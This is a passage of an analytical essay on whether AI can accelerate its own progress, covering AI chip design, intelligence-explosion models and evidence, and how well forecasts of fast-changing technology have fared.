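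It is still odd that growth stayed so close to 35% a year while research effort rose so much. One plausible explanation, from *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (2011), is that engineers in many fields improve their technology in steps and set each goal as a percentage gain over what they have already achieved. Equal percentage gains produce an exponential curve. From the 1990s, chip companies published shared roadmaps so that the makers of machines, materials and software could prepare for the same generation of chips. A company that fell behind lost customers, and one that got far ahead would have had to wait for its suppliers. Companies therefore had good reason to hire as many engineers as the schedule required.

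Jurvetson instead argues from the smoothness of the trend that its pace does not depend on the economy, since the Great Depression, the world wars and later recessions made no real difference to it. But his trend for the years before 1960 rests on few machines, plotted on a scale where a delay of a few years is hard to see. The measurements by Bloom and colleagues, which cover a shorter period in more detail, suggest that the pace depended heavily on how much companies spent.

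The chip data also offer some support for believers in acceleration. Research effort doubled about every ten years and chip density every two, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. If chips could have done the research themselves, so that twice as much computing meant twice as much research effort, growth would have sped up dramatically. The feedback was weaker than this because computers did only some of the work and the industry had to recruit people for the rest.

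### AI as a chip designer

AI could change this by taking over more of the engineers' work. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a program, later named AlphaChip, that arranges the large blocks of a chip. They reported that it produced layouts in less than six hours that were at least as good as those that took engineers months. Google used it for several generations of its TPUs, the chips it designs for AI.

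Other chip researchers disputed the result. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego tried to reproduce it and found that older methods and commercial software usually did better. Google's team replied that the San Diego group had not first trained the program on earlier chips and had given it far less computing power. *Nature* investigated the paper and did not retract it. Outsiders still can't repeat the most important comparisons, because these used Google's unreleased chip designs.

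Google's later results are easier to interpret. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a computer program and automatic tests score each version. The system uses the best versions in the next round of prompts. One resulting program, a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Another change removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for a forthcoming TPU.

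AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on. It made a common matrix calculation 23% faster, which cut training time by only 1%. A 23% speedup cuts a calculation's time by about 19%, so this calculation must have accounted for only about 5% of training time, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, means improving by about 41% a year, so engineers would need many 1% gains each year to match it.

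The savings in engineers' time are more impressive. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimising such calculations from weeks to days. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers now regularly use the system in designing the next generation of TPUs. It also found better rules for what a chip's fast local memory should keep in two days, a task that had taken people months. Google has since made the system available to its cloud customers, according to a July 2026 update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

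Other companies report large savings too. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports in *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) that AI is reducing the usual 18 to 24 months of chip design to less than a year. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom took nine months to take Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, from first design to tape-out, when designers send the finished plans to the factory. OpenAI says that its models sped up the work, but does not say by how much. Broadcom's long experience with custom chips and Jalapeño's single purpose must also have helped. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that Jalapeño is more efficient than Nvidia's Blackwell, though this is to be expected of a specialised chip.

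AI agents can design new kinds of processor. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that one such design did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional processor, or 3.83 times as much on tasks for which AI had not tuned the programs. These figures come from tests run before anyone had manufactured the chip.

Harder tests show that AI is still far from replacing a design team. In October 2026, Nvidia and ChipAgents, a startup that sells AI tools to chip designers, released a deliberately difficult set of chip-design tasks. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best agent scored 16.6%. Huxiu notes that chip companies keep most real designs private, so a shortage of examples to learn from may be part of the problem.

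Chips also keep getting harder to design. *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, is preparing AI tools to speed up design as each manufacturing process becomes more complex. Synopsys, a leading maker of design software, plans to release seven specialised agents by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). If tools like these raise productivity faster than the difficulty grows, the doubling time will begin to shrink. Google's four new TPU systems in one year, announced in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026), may be an early sign of this. But companies can release more versions of a chip each year without the best one improving any faster.

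### Factories and memory

Most of these tools help engineers use transistors well, while Moore's law depends mainly on factories making them smaller. AI has helped less with that so far, though one company, Substrate, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of chip manufacturing run several times as fast.

After a chip is designed, it still has to be manufactured and deployed. Jalapeño was already running in the laboratory in June 2026, but *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026) gives the end of the year as the start of its deployment in data centres. If a chip normally takes 21 months to design and another 12 to manufacture, test and install in quantity, cutting the design time to nine months shortens the whole cycle from 33 months to 21, and eliminating design time entirely would still leave 12 months.

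New factories take longer and are becoming more expensive. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. Under a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, though Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate of three. Doubling every four years means a 32-fold increase over two decades, while the world economy roughly doubles. About two dozen companies made the most advanced chips around 2000, and only three do now. Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that such bottlenecks are a general problem, and that even with a million times as many programmers, hardware production and energy would soon limit progress.

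Memory chips became a bottleneck in 2026. AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, and manufacturers could not expand production quickly enough to supply both data centres and everyone else. The shortage raised the prices of phones and personal computers.

The shortage weakens the wider loop, because schools and laboratories outside the AI industry can buy less computing with the same money. It also limits the benefit of better chip designs, because a new AI processor is of little use without memory. Software improvements avoid most of these delays. For example, Google could use AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule on machines it already owned.

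## Feedback from smarter-than-human AI

Computers have done only part of the work of designing better chips, so companies have had to keep hiring researchers. If an AI could do all of it, a company could add researchers by running more copies, and each improvement to the AI would speed up the search for the next one.

The British statistician I. J. Good described this second loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument has three steps:

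1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine could design machines better than itself, and those could design better ones still.

Good believed that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, with AI rapidly becoming more capable because AI systems were improving AI systems. His argument supports the claim that the machine could improve on its builders' work, since it is a better designer than they are. But it doesn't establish how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to design. If each improvement is smaller or takes longer than the last, there may be no explosion.

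In 1993, Vinge gave a reason to expect the steps to be quick. Natural selection tests each variation on real animals, which takes generations. People can imagine what would happen and drop a bad idea without trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines to simulate outcomes faster still, and to leave people as far behind as people had left other animals. A mind working a thousand times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

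In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, described this feedback as a mathematical series in his essay *Staring into the Singularity*. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the opening. Computing speed doubles every two years, and Yudkowsky asked what happens once AIs running on those computers do the research. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so two years of work takes them one year. The next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. Yudkowsky used "Singularity" for the point at which the series reaches its limit.

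His series assumes that every doubling takes the same two years of work. In the chip industry, each doubling of density took about 14% more research than the last. With that correction, the doublings take 24 months, 13.7 months, 7.8 months and so on, and the total rises from 4 years to about 4.7. The growing difficulty of chip design therefore makes little difference to his conclusion. Manufacturing makes a much bigger difference, because a faster mind still has to wait for someone to build the chips.

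### How quickly the problems get harder

AI software has no factories to wait for. Better training methods, data and model designs let a company reach the same ability with less computing, and it can use them on chips it already owns. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if AI did all of this research while the number of chips stayed the same. They present their answer in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

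Their model depends mainly on research returns, or r, the number of times the software's efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 0.5, doubling efficiency takes two doublings of all the research done so far. In general, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each new doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But after each doubling the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who get through the work in half the time. Each doubling therefore takes

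2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table starts from a first doubling of 12 months.

| r | First four doublings, in months | Time until software is about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | 53 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |

If r is 0.7, AI still does all the research and benefits from its own improvements, but progress slows down. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after 9.2 years when r is 1.2 and after 3.4 years when r is 2. No finite r gives Yudkowsky's series, because halving the time every round would require 1/r to be zero.

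Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that r was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.4 for image recognition. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a central estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Recent growth rates give a similar range for r. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, if progress is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They cite one estimate that efficiency has tripled every year in the first stage of training alone, and another that it has grown tenfold a year across all stages. If research effort has grown about 3.3-fold a year, as the total number of AI chips has, the first estimate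 makes r about 0.9 and the second about 1.9. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise, and recommend experiments to improve them.

Hanson's objection that design problems get harder does not by itself refute the argument, since r already includes the extra difficulty. In the third row of the table, each doubling takes 78% more work than the one before, yet progress still accelerates. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a stronger case against an intelligence explosion. He argues that an explosion would require growth to accelerate over many orders of magnitude, and that its supporters have far too little evidence for such an extraordinary claim. Good ideas become harder to find, and exponential growth in inputs has often produced only linear improvement.

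Computer chess is a favourite example of that last point. Princeton CITP plots the best programs' ratings on the Elo scale, on which a player 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time. The ratings rose in nearly a straight line for over 30 years while computing power and the quality of algorithms grew exponentially. But Elo is logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the stronger player's odds by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The feedback loop depends less on either measure than on how much faster a better AI can do research.

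Thorstad has a stronger argument when he doubts that growth could stay fast for so long, because r may fall as the best opportunities run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that uses half of a chip's capacity. AI might improve the program quickly, but its efficiency can only double. Progress also stalls if AI speeds up one necessary part of training but can't speed up another. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

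Davidson and Houlden allowed for limits to how efficient software can become. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would fit more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten. Three to ten years of progress in one would still be very fast by any historical standard, but well short of Yudkowsky's infinity.

### How much of the research AI can do

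All of this assumes that AI does every step of the research: choosing a problem, thinking of something to try, designing an experiment, writing the code and deciding what the result means. If people still have to do one of these steps at their usual speed, that step will soon hold up the others.

AI agents can already do most of the programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether they can also design good experiments and draw the right conclusions, a skill researchers call experimental taste. In an example that Jaffe and Sherburn wrote but did not use, the researcher has 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose the 500 million that will best train a small language model.

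The model being tested describes each experiment in words. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty models each tried the tasks six times. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, worked under the same limits with the same AI programmer. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

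The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as those experts, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person. Since December 2025 the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then.

The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be right because improvements usually come slowly late in an attempt, so a model that works only slightly better can match the expert's final score many hours sooner. The efficiency trend is more relevant if AI companies are short mainly of computing power, while the slower trend is a better guide if they need results better than anyone has achieved.

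TasteVal is also tidier than most research, because the models could check their progress against reliable scores, most of which took under ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54. This comparison is unfair to the model, because the experts had been able to see their scores, and with only four tasks the drop could be chance. The models were also worse than the best people at telling a real improvement from random variation. Good human researchers measured that variation in their first experiment, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

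None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either. About 72% of them combined existing components, 20% adjusted a known recipe and 8% changed an existing component. The lack of inventions may therefore be due more to the tasks than to the models.

AI agents have done badly at open-ended research so far. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, published in July 2026, in which agents worked on questions whose answers human researchers had found but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering and produced finished research, but the original researchers judged that neither result was good enough. Two cases are a very small sample, and the researchers may have been hard to please on questions they had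 just spent months answering.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares possible improvements to apples on a tree, with AI taking the ones it can easily reach. The post cites an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who let agents improve a small language model. The agents found real improvements, but many were adjustments to numerical settings, and one was a different random seed. Karpathy found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas. If most of AI's contributions are like this, companies may get a burst of improvements and then find that the rest still need people.

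AI can therefore clearly do the programming in the loop and, on small problems with quick and reliable scores, design the experiments. None of these tests showed that AI can invent a new method or choose problems worth solving.

### Experiments need computing power

Even an excellent AI researcher has to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. If the number of chips is fixed, a million new AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

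Suppose labour and experimental computing matter equally, so that doubling both doubles research effort, while doubling only one multiplies it by √2, or about 1.4. Doubling the AI's efficiency then makes research only about 1.4 times as fast, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter only if r is above 2. With Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r = 1.2, each takes 26% longer than the one before, so the explosion in the earlier table no longer happens.

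Defenders of the loop can reply that a fixed number of chips can run more experiments as software improves. When training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing, a company can run twice as many experiments on such models. An AI that chooses its experiments twice as well also gets twice as much out of each chip, which is what TasteVal set out to measure. If these gains are large enough, better software multiplies experiments as well as researchers, and the threshold returns to near 1.

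Small experiments may not be enough, though, because some improvements show their full benefit only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If companies have achieved many of their past gains by moving to larger runs, such gains will shrink once the number of chips stops growing, and estimates of r from past data will be too high. Davidson accepts this but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, too short a time for the size of training runs to change much, and asks them to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

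Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in model ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and outsiders had usually overestimated the computing used to train them.

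This is good evidence that AI can improve a great deal without ever-larger final training runs. It is weaker evidence that AI could improve without more chips, because a company can keep its final runs modest while using far more computing power on the experiments that lead to them. Kaplan himself called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Whether AI is already accelerating its own progress

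A company where people still do some of the research can also benefit from the loop, but less. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply the effect of extra research on algorithms, the effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities, and the effect of those abilities on the amount of research. Progress keeps accelerating if the product is greater than 1.

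Using published estimates for the first two, Cunningham and colleagues find that each additional point on Epoch's Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to keep the process accelerating. Since coding agents arrived, the actual gain has been around 9% per point. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain and 15% to a fourfold one. By this estimate, AI was helping to improve AI, but not by enough. They call the calculation rough and think the effect has been getting stronger.

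They based the 9% on reported gains in engineers' productivity and left out any improvement in the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn add that improvement, using their TasteVal results, and find that a fully automated company would pass the threshold under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would pass only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and under none of them if experiments took up more than about 30% of spending. Companies that spend so much of their computing on experiments would find these conditions quite hard to meet.

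The most direct evidence so far is METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as in the previous year. According to Lorica, METR spent eleven weeks examining computing, staffing and performance data and interviewing about 15 employees. The investigators were confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI assistance, though they thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. They saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speedup from increasing over the next year.

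Cotra argues that doubling overall progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If AI affects only the algorithms, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster work also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the increase needed by now at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelvefold.

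Those numbers are much higher than the ones METR (2026) obtained in a survey published in May. The median participant said that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the version of the question. Participants also said the tools had made them about three times as fast. METR suspects that even these answers are too high, and its own staff gave some of the lowest. Anthropic's researchers have newer models that outsiders can't use, which may account for part of the difference. Kwa, a researcher at METR, also cautions that faster programming does little for research once other work becomes the bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time on work that AI can't speed up, even instant programming can only double what they get done.

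The speedup may also have a different cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment page on the forum LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain that. Anthropic's models showed a similar one-time speedup in late 2025. Anthropic may have expanded the same kind of training a year later, in which case its faster progress is only weak evidence that AI is contributing to research.

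METR's attribution of the faster pace to AI deserves some weight because METR saw evidence that it could not publish. AI probably now speeds up AI research noticeably. It is much less certain that each speedup is helping to produce the next, because a single doubling of pace could come from a one-off improvement or be the start of a series, and outsiders have only about a year of data.

### A century of progress in a decade

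Faster AI research brings the far future closer only if it speeds up other things as well. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. Their argument depends only on AI becoming about as good as human researchers and then much more numerous, not on it improving without limit.

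Human research effort grows by roughly 4% a year, which multiplies it about 50-fold over a century. If a century's worth of progress takes that much growth, because ideas keep getting harder to find, then achieving it in a decade would require research effort to grow by about 48% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI companies' capacity to run their models was growing about 25-fold a year, as they added chips and ran each model more efficiently. Once AI did as much research as people, total research effort could grow far faster than 48% a year, even if growth in that capacity slowed greatly.

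This argument is less sensitive to r than the software loop, because it relies on more chips and already assumes that new ideas get harder to find. Its weak point is the assumption that progress depends mainly on research effort. Past researchers also had laboratories, factories and customers, which grew along with their numbers, and AI can't multiply those 50-fold just by running more copies.

Max More, a philosopher otherwise very optimistic about technology, raised a similar objection to Vinge in 1998. He expected machines to become more intelligent than people, but thought this would bring a surge rather than a Singularity, by which he meant a sudden break with everything before it. Superintelligent machines would still have to run experiments in the physical world and deal with companies, laws and customers that adapt slowly. A machine might design a power station in an afternoon, but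 someone would still have to get permission and a bank loan, then pour the concrete.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a version of this that could begin inside AI companies. They distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. Algorithms are comparatively easy to test, so AI may become extremely good at improving them while its usefulness to hospitals or builders grows no faster than before. AI progress could then accelerate for years without most people's lives changing much faster.

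One reply is that intelligence can shorten many of these delays. Better simulations replace some experiments, robots can work all night, and a government that approves power stations quickly will attract the companies that want to build them. But More's objection still applies to the delays that remain. If unavoidable waiting takes up a tenth of the time needed for each advance, even unlimited intelligence can speed up progress only tenfold, just enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. If waiting takes up a quarter of the time, the same progress takes at least 25 years, or about a generation, and if it takes up half, at least 50 years.

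Waiting matters less for advances that do not depend on one another. A drug trial that lasts seven years delays the first results by seven years, but companies with enough patients and money could run a thousand trials at once instead of ten. After the initial delay, a hundred times as many drugs would finish testing each year. Delays slow progress most when people must build and use one advance before starting the next, as chipmakers do with each generation of factories.

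## Whether faster change makes the future harder to predict

Step 4 of the argument assumes that forecasts fail when the world changes quickly. Two events of 1989 suggest that the connection is loose.

The 1975 version of Moore's law, applied from Intel's 4004 onward, gives about 1.18 million transistors on a chip in 1989. Intel's 486, released that April, had about 1.2 million. Other chips fit the rule less closely. Still, few technologies have ever changed faster, and anyone could have used simple arithmetic to forecast this one 14 years ahead.

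The Berlin Wall fell seven months after Intel's 486 processor came out, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union no longer existed, though its technology had been changing slowly. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s Tetlock found respected analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Hardly any of them expected the country to disappear so soon. The dissident Andrei Amalrik had asked in a 1970 essay whether it would survive until 1984, but he thought a war with China would destroy it. Knowing how fast Soviet technology would improve would not have helped anyone foresee the collapse.

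Two hand-picked cases can't show that speed and unpredictability are unrelated in general. Among the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, the ones that improved faster also had larger random shocks. In their model, if a technology's average yearly improvement doubles and its shocks stay the same size, forecasts of its cost are no less accurate. But if everything happens twice as fast, including the shocks, a 15-year forecast becomes as hard as a 30-year forecast used to be. Step 4 therefore depends on surprises coming faster as well as improvements.

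### The opaque wall

Vinge expected forecasts to fail for a different reason. He thought people could follow ordinary technical progress, even if it was very fast, but would understand a world run by superhuman minds about as well as a goldfish understands ours. His "opaque wall" therefore depends on who is making the changes, and would be there even if superhuman intelligence took a century to arrive.

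Several writers replied to Vinge in 1998. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that people used "singularity" for three separate things: extremely fast change, the arrival of superintelligence, and a future that nobody can predict. He thought the first two could happen without the third. He argued that unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means nobody could ever know anything useful about the world after the singularity. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they couldn't tell what effect their actions would have.

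Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread into space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, economics would explain part of their behaviour. People would build the first one and could influence its values, and it would be powerful enough to shape the world to fit them. A forecaster could therefore list the values its builders were likely to choose and work out where each would lead. Bostrom accepted that this method could fail if the builders made a serious mistake, and that it might be hard to work out what a world shaped to fit a given value would look like.

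Even if these predictions are right, they don't let us predict ordinary life any further ahead. Knowing that probes will one day leave for other stars doesn't help anyone guess how people will earn a living in 2050. Similarly, Bostrom conjectures in later work that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. If he is right, we can use physics to foresee many future capabilities, but not when they will arrive or what people will do with them.

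The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned what "unknowable" meant. In his view, an event is predictable to some degree if we have reason to give different outcomes different probabilities. Before the 1996 American election, for example, Bill Clinton was not certain to beat Bob Dole, but he was clearly more likely to win. Nielsen thought people could make such predictions about a world dominated by AI, at least by ruling things out. Relativity makes faster-than-light signals very unlikely. Quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Physicists noticed this only in 1982, though the facts behind the proof had been known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have also proved that some problems take impractically long on any ordinary or quantum computer, however it is programmed.

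This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we can know nothing about such a world, but its standard is so low that a forecaster who gives two outcomes 51% and 49% meets it. Useful forecasts of how people will live and govern themselves require much more. Nielsen himself was unsure that we could say much about future political and economic institutions, since forecasters did so badly with the existing ones.

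Hanson objected to the goldfish comparison. A goldfish doesn't understand people because it can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can and already know a good deal about minds in general from computer science, economics and psychology. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. Hanson therefore saw no reason why better minds should be beyond explanation. He agreed that a greater variety of minds would make the future somewhat harder to foresee, but he saw no sharp limit: "our vision just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual." He also complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking past a certain point, and he asked Vinge to discourage this.

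In the studies covered earlier, forecasts became worse gradually, and at different rates for different questions. But none of those forecasts spanned the arrival of minds better than ours, so they can't rule out a sudden limit to prediction at that point. A steep enough gradual decline would have much the same effect. If people could see only five years ahead, the near future would last five years, even if a few facts about physics remained predictable beyond that.

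Another contributor, Alexander Chislenko, suggested that how far ahead the future becomes confusing depends on the observer. Few people understood the economy and technology of 1998, so for most people the future was already about as confusing as it could get. A chip designer might foresee the next ten years of computing quite well, while a shopkeeper is surprised every year. Such differences help explain why experts can disagree about when the near future ends.

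### Knowing who will win

A chess player can foresee the result of a game without foreseeing the moves. Yudkowsky used games like chess to explain how we can reason about minds cleverer than our own. A weaker player can't predict every move of a much stronger one, because anyone who could would be able to play those moves and be just as strong. But the weaker player can still be almost certain of losing. On the Elo scale, a player 800 points behind should expect to score about one point in a hundred games. A larger gap makes the result more certain and the stronger player's moves harder to guess.

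Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that people cannot always predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could do so would be equally intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. The proof rules out only exact and consistent prediction of individual decisions. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than chance, and that the designers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew it would try to win but not which moves it would choose.

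Forecasters usually need general results more than individual moves, which favours Yudkowsky's side of the argument. Yampolskiy also cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these, finding out what every cell will do requires running the whole process. Israeli and Goldenfeld still found simpler rules that predict what the same grids do on a larger scale. Forecasting the main features of the world is similarly large-scale, and doesn't require knowing what each person or machine will do.

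Predicting the effects of a powerful AI is harder than the comparison with chess suggests, though. We know a chess player's goal is to win, but forecasters may not know a powerful AI's goals, and there may be many AIs with conflicting ones. Even in chess, the result is hard to predict when the players are equally strong. We can also predict who will win without knowing which pieces will be left on the board at the end, and questions about jobs, families and governments are more like questions about the pieces.

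### Forecasts within an era

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said in a 2013 talk that predictability is good within eras, meaning periods in which one kind of ability matters most, such as handling large amounts of data, but "lousy" between them. He also thought that fields driven by new ideas are inherently unpredictable. He called AI the hare and whole-brain emulation (scanning a brain and running a copy of it on a computer) the tortoise. Emulation needs better scanners and more computing power, which tend to improve steadily. AI might need an idea that nobody has had yet, which could come next year or in fifty years.

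This explains both events of 1989. Moore's law was a forecast within an era, since engineers kept shrinking the same kind of transistor. The Soviet collapse ended a political era that most analysts had expected to continue. This explanation also fits Hanson's account of economic history, in which the growth rate holds steady for a long time and then jumps.

If Sandberg is right, faster change makes the future less predictable mainly by shortening eras. If eras end at random moments, on average every L years, the chance that none ends during the period of a 25-year forecast is e^(−25/L).

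| Average length of an era | Chance of 25 years without a break |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 78% |
| 50 years | 61% |
| 25 years | 37% |
| 10 years | 8% |

A world with fast improvement and long eras would be easy to forecast, as chips were. But people usually recognise an era only once it is over, so nobody knows which row of the table applies now.

How much a shorter horizon matters also depends on what else speeds up. In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson argues that "soon" means little unless we say compared with what. If a cancer grows ten times as fast as expected but researchers find cures a hundred times as fast, the patient is better off. Writing about conflict between people and their more advanced descendants, Hanson imagines as much change in the next 300 years as in the last 100,000, which is more than 300 times as fast on average. If the descendants also live faster lives, each generation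 still has to deal only with the next, as parents and children always have.

The same reasoning applies to forecasts. A town that needs 20 years to build a flood barrier has to forecast the sea level 20 years ahead. If it could build the barrier in two years, a two-year forecast would be enough. A society that plans, builds and changes its mind ten times as fast could therefore be no worse prepared even if it could predict only one-tenth as many years ahead.

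But some human schedules won't speed up. A child who starts school at five will look for a first job about 15 years later, and people pay into pensions for 40 years. Planning for either requires forecasts that cover those periods. Hanson's example avoids this problem because his descendants are faster too, perhaps as copies of human minds running on computers. People with ordinary bodies living alongside much faster machines could forecast fewer years ahead but would still have to plan for the same periods.

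### How forecasts of AI have fared

AI is the best current test of step 4, because it is changing very quickly and many people have recorded forecasts about it. Between June and October 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast dangers to humanity, as well as nearer events that could be used to judge their accuracy. Some were specialists in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

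Superforecasters and specialists both did badly on AI. Four questions covered progress on three benchmarks and when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. Both groups were most surprised that AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered only 2.3% likely and specialists 8.6%.

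More recent predictions were also too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, but AI had already reached 94% by September 2026.

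| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
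| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment by late 2026 | No large effect (most forecasters) | No large effect |

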